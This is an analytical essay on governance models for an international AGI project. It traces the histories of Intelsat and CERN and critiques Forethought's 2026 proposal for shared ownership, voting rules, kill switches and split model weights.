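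Xi Jinping used the same occasion to urge the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A year earlier, Xi had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules. In its report on that speech (via LexisNexis), Reuters said the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. A compulsory world authority has very little chance under the Trump administration.

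A voluntary joint venture need not count as regulation. Governments could pool money, buy chips and hire companies to train a model, under contracts that bind only the signatories. The administration might even see such a project as a way to compete with China. It already intervenes in the AI industry for that purpose. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule covering advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard describes the rule as an attempt to keep China from using computing power abroad.

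Forethought's exclusive project would be much harder to present this way, because American companies would have to stop training frontier models unless the project hired them, and foreign governments would have a say in which models it released. That would be regulation by almost any definition, and Trump's sentence rules it out in either wording.

Forethought does not expect such a project in today's politics. It wants a detailed design ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. But an event alarming enough to make the United States share control of AGI could also revive interest in compulsory control, which the bombing of Hiroshima prompted in 1945.

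## How did Intelsat share ownership of a strategic technology?

The United States could have built a satellite network without partners. It had a technical lead, the only Western rockets able to launch communications satellites, and American investors willing to pay. It shared ownership of the satellites anyway, but kept the rockets and the military systems to itself.

### Why the United States set up COMSAT

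In 1960, AT&T was the company most likely to build an international satellite network. It ran most American telephone service and carried almost all of the country's overseas calls. That summer it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, that it planned a global system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network would need many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Most overseas telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to reach poorer countries.

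The American government wanted satellite coverage to include former colonies. According to Forethought, officials hoped to keep these countries from becoming communist, spread American culture and draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. They also wanted a quick success in space. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how to win the space race, and the United States was already ahead in communications satellites. In May he announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing.

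US government departments disagreed about who should own the satellite technology. The Defense Department favoured a private company because it expected legislation for a public one to take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly.

The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (August 1962) authorised a profit-making company outside the government, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone companies and other carriers could own at most half of its shares, and no other shareholder could own more than 10%. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. No single carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not take over the board.

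The government kept considerable power over COMSAT. The President supervised its dealings with foreign governments, and the FCC regulated it. If the State Department decided that the national interest required a satellite link to a particular country, the FCC had to start proceedings to make COMSAT provide one. COMSAT would buy its launches from the government. Its first president, Joseph Charyk, had been Under Secretary of the Air Force, according to *Live via Satellite*, a book about the company.

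### The interim agreements of 1964

American officials expected most of the opposition to come from European governments, which owned cable and radio networks that satellites might undercut. The Europeans met three times in 1963 to discuss whether and how to join, then negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms available. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

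*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains two linked agreements that the partners opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first, and the bodies that would fund the system signed the second, including COMSAT for the United States, the Postmaster General for Britain, and a telephone company for Japan. Each investor owned a share of the satellites and their control equipment in proportion to what it paid. The investors did not jointly own the ground stations that sent and received calls.

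The founders expected the system to cost $200 million. Each investor paid a fixed percentage of the cost, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes on the governing committee. An investor with less than 1.5% could get a seat only by joining with others to reach that level.

The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

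COMSAT was both the largest owner and the manager. It designed, bought and operated the satellites under the committee's policies, and needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000.

### How the votes worked

The annex to the agreement gives the United States 61.0% of the votes. Forethought's figure of 60.1% appears to be a slip, because it does not fit the rule for new members, who could receive up to 17% of the votes in total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. That would reduce a starting share of 61.0% to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also gives. Starting from 60.1%, the United States would fall to 49.9% and lose its majority.

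| Members | Votes at founding (%) | Votes if newcomers received the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could pass them alone. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes between them to attend.

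Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and standards for ground stations. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member. The United States held 61 votes at the start, so 73.5 were needed. All the other members together had only 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

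The Europeans could also block these decisions if they stayed together. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan had 69.5 votes between them, four short of the total required, so they needed Britain (8.4), France or West Germany (6.1 each), or a group of smaller European members.

The Europeans could block the most urgent decisions for only sixty days. If the committee had not chosen the satellites for basic global coverage by then, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes. The same rule applied to the budgets, contracts and launches of the first phases. The lower margin set the threshold at 69.5 votes, exactly what the United States and its three non-European partners held, so they could proceed without European support.

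The rule also gave the three some bargaining power, because the United States needed all of them to pass a decision that a united Europe opposed. Japan had only 2 votes, but without them the United States would have needed a European ally. The required margin stayed at 12.5 votes for decisions on charges, ground-station standards and later generations of satellites.

Europe's power to block shrank as other countries joined. Once new members held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European founders could supply the full 12.5% without European help. With 17%, the new members could do so alone. This assumes that they all voted with the United States, but Washington had set out to win over many of them.

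Forethought points out that, in practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is only weak evidence that members had equal influence, because they could predict how a vote would go.

### What the partners received

The arrangement produced results quickly. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the partners signed anything, and it went into orbit on 6 April 1965. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, though the 1964 agreement had aimed for late 1967. The satellites were geostationary, the type the American government had preferred to AT&T's. Each stayed above one point on the equator, so the ground stations could be simpler.

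Members received satellite links, a return on their capital, a chance to win contracts and access to technical information. But the rules favoured the United States, which already had a satellite industry. COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and would spread work among the members only when competing bids were about equal. By the early 1970s the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital, while American suppliers were receiving 92% of its spending.

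There were also limits on sharing technical information. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. Knowledge about rockets and launching was excluded, and the shared budget did not cover rocket development. So European companies could learn to make parts for an Intelsat satellite without learning how to launch one.

### The permanent agreement

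As it had promised, the United States called a conference in February 1969 to negotiate permanent terms. The talks lasted more than two years, and a joint proposal from Japan and Australia became the basis for the final draft. The resulting agreement, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973.

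Voting power now depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess went in equal parts to the other governors on the board. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it
- all the governors except three supported it, however many votes they held

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision, whereas it had needed none under the interim agreement. Each member state also had one vote in a new Assembly.

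COMSAT also lost its role as Intelsat's manager. It stayed on as a contractor for six years, until early 1979, while Intelsat appointed its own director general and staff.

Members found it harder to settle whether they could build separate systems. The 1964 agreement had committed them to a single global system, and Forethought reads this as ruling out regional ones. The United States wanted to keep that position. Under the compromise, a member planning its own international system for public use had to consult the Assembly, which would decide within six months whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly's findings were only recommendations. For a purely domestic system, members had to consult the board only about technical compatibility.

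The promise of better terms worked, and the United States gave up its absolute veto within nine years. But it could still stop a competing system in another way.

### American control of launches

In September 1965, five months after Early Bird's launch, Bundy (1965) informed government agencies in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* that President Johnson had approved a policy on helping foreign countries with communications satellites. The policy barred agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage separate systems, and required countries receiving any help to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules.

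A revised policy was somewhat more flexible. Under *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), the United States "may decline" to supply important technology if the buyer would use it in a way inconsistent with the single global system. The policy covered whole satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods and launches, even for experimental satellites. Officials did not have to accept a buyer's assurances and could investigate its plans themselves. They would enforce the policy through export licences.

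The United States could enforce the Intelsat agreement by refusing to launch a competitor's satellites. This was much easier than using the inspectors and penalties proposed in the Baruch Plan, and Intelsat had neither. But it would work only until another country was willing and able to sell launches.

Europe was already trying to build a rocket through the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), established in 1964. ELDO based its design on a British missile, Blue Streak. American officials had mixed feelings about this civilian project, which might draw money and engineers away from France's nuclear missiles but could also launch satellites that competed with Intelsat's. In July 1966 President Johnson approved a policy of helping ELDO, and the United States made its offer in August. *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*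 (Rostow, 1966) made any help subject to US policies on communications satellites and the spread of missiles.

### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

France and West Germany tested the American policy with Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites that combined two national projects. Its supporters hoped it would help French and German industry and strengthen Europe's position in the Intelsat talks.

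In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA replied in October that it would provide them for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this to mean that NASA would refuse to launch a commercial version. They chose the European rocket, although it was more expensive and less certain to work.

The American terms changed again during the Intelsat negotiations. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, offered to launch European satellites as long as Intelsat made no finding against them. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of Intelsat's members would have to vote against a satellite to block its launch. In February 1971 Johnson told them that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. COMSAT and the American aerospace industry had pressed for these tougher terms. Even if the findings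 of Intelsat's Assembly were only recommendations under the treaty, the US government would treat them as binding when it decided whether to provide a rocket.

Symphonie then lost its European launch option when ELDO's Europa II rocket failed in November 1971 and the programme ended in April 1973. The directors turned to both superpowers for a launch. The Soviet Union was willing but could not launch before 1976, so the directors signed an agreement with the United States in June 1974. France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put it into regular service.

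The satellites launched from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a stricter condition, under which the owners could use the satellites only for experimental and humanitarian purposes. On either account, Symphonie could not become the commercial competitor that its designers first intended.

European governments approved Ariane, their own independent rocket, in July 1973. The final Symphonie contract came almost a year later, so its restrictions cannot have caused that decision. The American reply of 1968 and the change of terms in 1971 could have contributed, and historians generally accept that American launch policy had some influence.

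Venditti (2019) points to another motive for Ariane, arguing that European countries struggled to compete in an American-dominated aerospace market unless they pooled their resources. The Europeans were also divided. Britain thought it cheaper to rely on American launches, and West Germany was more interested in working with NASA on Spacelab, a laboratory for the Space Shuttle. France had long wanted independence in rockets. The American restrictions probably made the French case easier to win, but France would have argued for a European rocket without them.

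Restrictions meant to protect an American monopoly had given Europe another reason to end it. Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, and Intelsat was one of its early customers. Looking back in the trade magazine Via Satellite in September 2026, the person who proposed the launch company Arianespace said that Intelsat's order had made the idea more credible. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

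### The military systems stayed separate

In August 1962, while Congress was creating COMSAT, a House subcommittee held hearings on how far a commercial system could meet military needs. The hearings were published as U.S. Congress' *Project Advent*. Advent was the Army's plan for a large communications satellite, which the government cancelled that year because it had become too heavy and expensive.

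The Pentagon seriously considered relying on COMSAT instead of its own satellites. In October 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, put a simpler military programme on hold while officials negotiated to rent capacity from the company, but the talks broke down in the summer of 1964. According to The Space Review's *When second best is good enough*, commercial providers could not meet many of the military's requirements, especially for secure communications.

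The Air Force launched its first seven operational communications satellites in June 1966. They were simple and took no commands from the ground, which made them harder for the Soviet Union to tamper with. According to the U.S. Space Force, four launches put 26 satellites in orbit. The Space Review gives a total of 35, but four launches of up to eight satellites each could have carried at most 32.

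American forces in the Pacific sent administrative and supply messages over commercial satellites and more sensitive traffic over military ones. One secret project used the military satellites to send detailed aerial photographs from Saigon to Washington for analysis.

Intelsat's permanent agreement kept civilian and military satellite communications apart. Intelsat could not provide specialised services for military purposes, and members did not have to consult it about satellites solely for national security. The United States also encouraged selected allies to pay to use its military system instead of building their own, as Rostow recorded in 1967, but this gave them no ownership of the system.

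American arms-export rules also restricted what Intelsat could learn. Forethought reports that Intelsat, as an international organisation, struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Its members could share the commercial technology without agreeing on who would control the military version, because the armed forces had separate satellites. A project to build a single very capable AI system might not be able to separate commercial and military work in this way.

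### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small, and China joined Intelsat in 1977. Competition came mainly from Intelsat's own members. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. Eutelsat, a European regional system, began operating in 1982. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

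Intelsat's pricing rules made it hard to respond to competition. It had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competitors pushed prices down in rich countries, it also had to lower them in poorer ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Wealthy members had less reason to support the organisation once they could buy similar services elsewhere. The end of the Cold War also weakened American interest in using satellites to win over developing countries.

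In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies, which was to compete with it. Two years later the US Congress passed the ORBIT Act (U.S. Code, *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*, 2002), which amended the 1962 act to open up the market. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

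## What would an Intelsat for AGI look like?

In March 2025, Forethought published a report by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar that argued for copying Intelsat, the satellite organisation, in an AGI project. The report drew lessons from Intelsat but left the project's design to later work. In January 2026, MacAskill published a full proposal with a draft treaty in plain English. He presented it as unfinished, expected many of the specifics to be wrong, and did not plan to continue this line of research.

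### The argument of the 2025 report

MacAskill and Hadshar's main claim is that a leading country can serve its own interests by sharing a technology. The United States committed itself to a shared satellite system before consulting its future partners, who had put no substantial pressure on it. It wanted credit for bringing satellites to poorer countries, and imposing an American system would have undermined that goal. It also needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies and accept ground stations.

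Forethought says an international AGI project could bring the United States foreign talent and money, more influence over how the technology develops, greater legitimacy and perhaps greater market power. These seem weaker reasons to share control than the United States had in 1962. American companies already hire foreign researchers and sell AI abroad without giving other governments a vote.

The report also presents Intelsat as evidence that governments can move quickly. Governments signed the interim agreements only two years after the American law of 1962, and the system reached global coverage eight years after Kennedy's first public commitment. The Americans were in a hurry partly because new transatlantic cables, planned for 1966, might have ruined the business case for satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that if AGI arrives within five years, there will be little time to set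 up a project. Two years would be fast for a treaty, but AI companies would keep training new models during the negotiations.

Another claim is that founders can influence which technology gets built, as the American government did when it favoured geostationary satellites over AT&T's design. An AGI project could use funding, guaranteed purchases and bans to favour safer applications. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while promoting forecasting and ethical deliberation. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. It may be harder than COMSAT's choice between kinds of satellite, because a model that is good at forecasting may also be good at AI research.

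MacAskill and Hadshar wrote that an Intelsat for AGI would be irrelevant if centralising AGI development is both undesirable and avoidable. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and a colleague, Tom Davidson, find it very unclear whether centralising would be good, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. MacAskill and Hadshar's 2025 report also left open how to enforce members' promises if one of them gained a decisive advantage over the rest.

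### Why several governments?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill warns that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Whoever ran the project would decide what values and instructions its AI followed. The AI might then speed up AI research so much that each advance made the next one faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. The project could soon automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. A government could seize a company that was approaching this position, but if a government ran the project, only other countries could stop it, by threatening war or cutting off chip supplies.

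He therefore wants several democracies to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. He does not think a worldwide democracy would add much, because going from a single ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. But by this arithmetic any large democracy acting alone, including the United States, would also be far more representative than a dictator, so the case for partners depends on how well they could check the strongest member.

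### The 2026 design

Under Forethought's proposal, a few democracies would first form a coalition to strengthen their bargaining position, then make a deal with the United States. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. It could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories. China and the European Union could also join as ordinary members.

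| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and the project would sell the last 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would hold about 1.9% and have a seat, but if they split it by size of economy, New Zealand would probably not get one.

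Votes would follow equity and not population, partly because AGI might let a country multiply its citizens, human or digital, to gain votes.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that drawback because a large lead would let the project stop and start when it needed to.

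His summary says members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would allow exceptions. A member could train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved.

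Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple version, the project would hide the decryption key *k* in an equation with five random coefficients:

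f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole equation and find *k*. Anyone with only five would learn nothing about the key, because every possible value would still fit. (Real systems do the calculation with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably did no unauthorised training above the threshold and did not attack members. They would then receive shares, restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Half of their 10% of the shares would be split equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive about 0.03% from the equal half, and a country with a sixth of their combined population would receive another 0.8%. The draft lists the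 right to buy frontier chips among the benefits for members, but not among those for non-members in good standing.

### How would a vote work?

Publishing a new model's weights is a "major" decision, like choosing the developer, deploying a model, amending the treaty or enforcing its rules. If the United States wanted to publish weights, Forethought's design would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty would require only two-thirds of the votes.

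In this example, governments have bought all the remaining shares, every share carries a vote, and the eight smaller founders have equal stakes. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand support the United States, which gives it 59.5 votes out of 100. It needs 66.7, and gets the other 7.2 from some of the newer members. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany vote against. The proposal passes under the treaty text but fails under the design, because only five founders support it and the design requires six.

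The allies could be even weaker in the early years, because the treaty does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes (77.6%) and could pass a major decision alone. If countries in good standing could vote too, it would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%), still just over two-thirds. Its percentage would stay the same if companies bought all the other shares, since companies cannot vote.

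MacAskill writes that the United States would have 52% of the votes, so he presumably does not intend this. But a working treaty would have to define the total and restore the founders' rule, because the main limit on American power disappears without that rule.

The United States could also block any major decision, because all the other shareholders together have only 48 votes. It could therefore veto its own punishment for breaking the treaty. Baruch wanted to abolish that kind of veto for every great power.

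Most other decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought describes the core of the plan as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The list of major decisions does not include the size of training runs or whether to pause one. MacAskill wants a monopoly largely so that the project can pause, yet the allies could not order a pause that the United States opposed. Their best chance would be to write the conditions for a pause into the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote.

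### How AGI differs from satellites

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four differences between AGI and satellites, and think none of them rules out the Intelsat model. One is that AGI is likely to be worth far more. Forethought gives estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and over $600 billion for today's AI market, and AGI could by definition do every kind of work. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that even a small share of such a large gain would be enough to attract allies. This is a good reason to expect countries to join, but the leading country would also have more to gain by breaking the agreement later.

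They accept that AGI's greater military importance would make the United States less willing to share it, and that secrecy laws might prevent sharing even if governments agreed. Their main answer is to limit membership, either to the Five Eyes or to a few founders with full access. The later design has four founders from outside the Five Eyes, so it gives up some of this protection. They also suggest that AI might monitor the project's models for military use. But if members stopped frontier training elsewhere, their armed forces, unlike those of Intelsat's members, would have no equally capable system of their own and would want to use the project's models.

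The third difference is that private companies own almost all the advanced AI chips, whereas the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved because of the cost, the military value, the safety risks and worries about monopoly, though they do not know when. But greater involvement could just as easily lead to a purely national project.

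The 2026 design tries to win companies over with contracts and shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a simpler way to spread ownership. Companies would keep developing AGI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy their shares. Foreigners would share the profits without their governments running the project. This would disrupt existing companies much less than the 2026 design, but foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government not to seize the business.

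The last difference is that the United States depends on TSMC and ASML. Forethought replies that this makes a deal more attractive to the United States. This is the most convincing of its four replies, because the dependence gives allies something to withhold. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this leverage may not last, since the United States could build its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to develop AGI. The plan also leaves Taiwan, where TSMC is based, out of the founding group that would use the leverage.

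### Leaks and other objections

One reader of the 2025 report thought that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading, and that this could outweigh all the arguments in favour. The reply was that some spread would be good, because it would reduce the concentration of power. The proposed project would also have few members, require strict security from contractors and governments, and share less than Intelsat did, with the model weights split into encrypted pieces. Member countries would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves and possibly publish it.

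These measures would help protect stored weights but would do less to protect training methods, which engineers can remember and describe. Data centres in several countries would also give spies more targets. MacAskill concedes that security could be harder with more participants than in a project run by the United States alone.

It is less clear whether an international project would be harder to secure than several private companies. A single project could concentrate its best security staff in one place and get more help from governments. However, Forethought notes that a single project might not have fewer components to defend, and that it could provoke larger and earlier attacks. Security is therefore a strong reason to prefer a national project to an international one, but a weak reason to leave development with the companies.

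When Forethought posted the 2026 design on the web forum LessWrong, one reader called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. He thought the Five Eyes would hold 67% of the votes, but that is the combined share of all nine founders. Under the founders' rule, the Five Eyes would also need at least one other founder for a major decision. His broader point is harder to answer. He argued that China would want more say, that Europeans had grown warier of the United States because of Greenland, and that people in Latin America and the Middle East had their own reasons for distrust. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself, because blocking one takes just over a third of the votes.

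Another reader asked which lessons from the Baruch Plan had shaped the design, given that the United States and China were already racing. Under the design, China can choose membership or good standing, and it loses AI-related trade if it refuses both. This would work only if China valued that trade more than its own frontier programme.

A third reader defended the project against the charge that it would concentrate power. The reader argued that one company might pull far ahead even without the project, and that the heads of the leading companies might all be Americans with similar opinions, while several governments would disagree more. This is a fair point about major decisions, but a single government would make the ordinary ones.

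In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the design, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI do what people want.

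He also thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. But he thinks they will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be a more important reason to join, and the United States would have less reason to accept limits on its control.

### Would a 52% share restrain the United States?

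The founders' rule would restrain the United States only while it obeyed the treaty. Half of the data centres, and probably many of the contractor's staff, would be on US soil. Forethought considers that the United States might seize the data centres after creating AGI. To prevent this, Forethought proposes the divided weights and kill switches, neither of which is in the draft treaty.

Dividing the weights protects them only while they are encrypted. To run or improve a model, the project has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the computers it uses may be able to copy them. This weakens the method as a limit on the United States, because its government could take a copy during any authorised use and would then no longer need the founders' keys. To prevent this, the founders would need secure hardware that even the host government could not open.

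Kill switches could stop the machines, but they could not recover a copy of the AI that someone had already moved. MacAskill admits that the United States would plausibly refuse to give foreign leaders kill switches. In a milder version he offers, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned the chips on its territory, the allies could destroy up to half of the project's computing power, but the American chips would keep running.

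The draft treaty also calls for limits on the AI's values, such as preventing loyalty to any one country or person. This could be a stronger protection, because even if a government seized the data centres, the AI would refuse to help it take power. But this would work only if the government could not retrain the model. The treaty's definition of "secure" includes models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, but the treaty gives no method for achieving this.

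An international project might also face weaker outside checks. Forethought notes that a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten than a single government. Its members would therefore have to rely more on internal checks.

The allies would have the most influence before the project succeeded, while the United States still needed their chips, money and researchers. If they wanted protection afterwards, they would have to insist on secure hardware and tamper-resistant models before contributing these resources. They could still do so if the United States held a 52% share, but that arrangement would give them no way to enforce the bargain once the United States no longer needed them.

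*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, describes a multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to one that the United States runs alone, and not necessarily as the ideal path. Even weak checks have some value in that comparison, because a president who wanted to take over the multilateral project would have to break a treaty openly, with foreign staff and governments watching, instead of giving an order to an American agency.

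## Why did governments agree to CERN, and what did they keep out of it?

CERN came partly out of the failed talks on the Baruch Plan. Physicists who advised the UN Atomic Energy Commission met day after day and learned to work with diplomats. According to *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961), they soon began applying this experience to their own problem, the cost of research equipment. François de Rose, the French representative, became friends with Robert Oppenheimer. In 2004 he told CERN that Oppenheimer had advised the Europeans to pool their efforts, because physics would soon need machines that no European country could afford alone.

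CERN had no reactor and did no weapons work. Governments agreed to share it largely because it left out the parts of nuclear research they most wanted to control themselves.

### How the laboratory began

By 1947 physicists in California were using a new accelerator to make discoveries that European physicists had no equipment to match. Accelerators drive particles such as protons to very high speeds, so that physicists can study their collisions. In 1949 de Rose toured European capitals with Francis Perrin, a French physicist, to promote a joint laboratory, and found little interest. Scientists feared that it would take money from their own laboratories. Officials associated "atomic research" with the bomb and worried about the American reaction. The laboratory was also harder to promote because a prominent Communist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, ran France's atomic energy commission.

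That December Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate, sent a message to the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne proposing an international laboratory with more money than any national one. He thought countries would find it easier to cooperate in science than in other fields because material and national interests mattered less there. His message did not mention nuclear physics, although the conference's resolution did. As Kowarski describes the dilemma behind this caution, the public was ready to pay for atomic research, but the subject also brought secrecy and national rivalry. High-energy physics, the study of particles in accelerators, was a solution because it was close enough to atomic energy to help national programmes and far enough from uranium fission to avoid the restrictions.

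On 7 June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, took up the idea in Florence at a conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that he wanted a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe with a cyclotron, a type of accelerator. The resolution UNESCO adopted authorised the agency to help set up regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort was not enough, but it did not name a field or region.

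Pierre Auger, the physicist who headed UNESCO's science department, turned the resolution into a plan with help from Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist. Auger picked a group of experts himself, whereas international bodies usually began by asking governments to appoint representatives. The experts worked out what to build before any government received a formal invitation. In May 1951 they proposed two accelerators, one to rival the most powerful in the world and a smaller one that could start experiments sooner. The British wanted a modest annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen instead. Petitjean (2006), in *Cool heads in the cold war*, quotes a British physicist who counted Auger's project among the "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO".

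Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and Britain took part as an observer. The agreement covered only planning, at an expected cost of $200,000 to $250,000, and every member could use the resulting designs freely. Amaldi ran the provisional organisation. Twelve founding states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. It took another fifteen months to come into force. Meanwhile, the organisation hired staff, reaching 120 by September 1954, and started digging on its site near Geneva, although much of the money spent would have been wasted if too few states had ratified.

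Brundage wants the partners in an AI project to commit gradually too, and CERN shows this can work. But Britain was the slowest to commit, and according to Petitjean it considered itself ahead of the other Europeans in particle physics. A leading AI company would have much more to lose than Britain did.

No Soviet-bloc country joined, and accounts differ on why. Kowarski writes that UNESCO invited all its European members to the founding conference and that Eastern Europe did not respond. Petitjean says the organisers had explicitly excluded those countries since December 1950. Yugoslavia, the only Communist founder, had fallen out with Stalin. The Soviet bloc later had its own joint institute at Dubna.

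### What the United States wanted from CERN

The United States never became a member, but the State Department had authorised Rabi's resolution. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, the historian Krige (2004) argues that European physicists valued the speech so highly because it showed that Washington would not obstruct them. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 had made American secrecy less useful, and the government had become more willing to share information with allies. According to CERN, the signatories of the 1952 agreement told Rabi it was the official birth of the project he had "fathered at Florence".

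Krige finds several American interests behind the proposal. American science depended heavily on European discoveries. Alan Waterman, the first head of the National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had built on foreign research. Rabi's speech came a few months after President Truman backed the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the bomb, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it would help if Europeans kept up the basic research. An open laboratory would also let American visitors find out informally what their European and Soviet colleagues could do.

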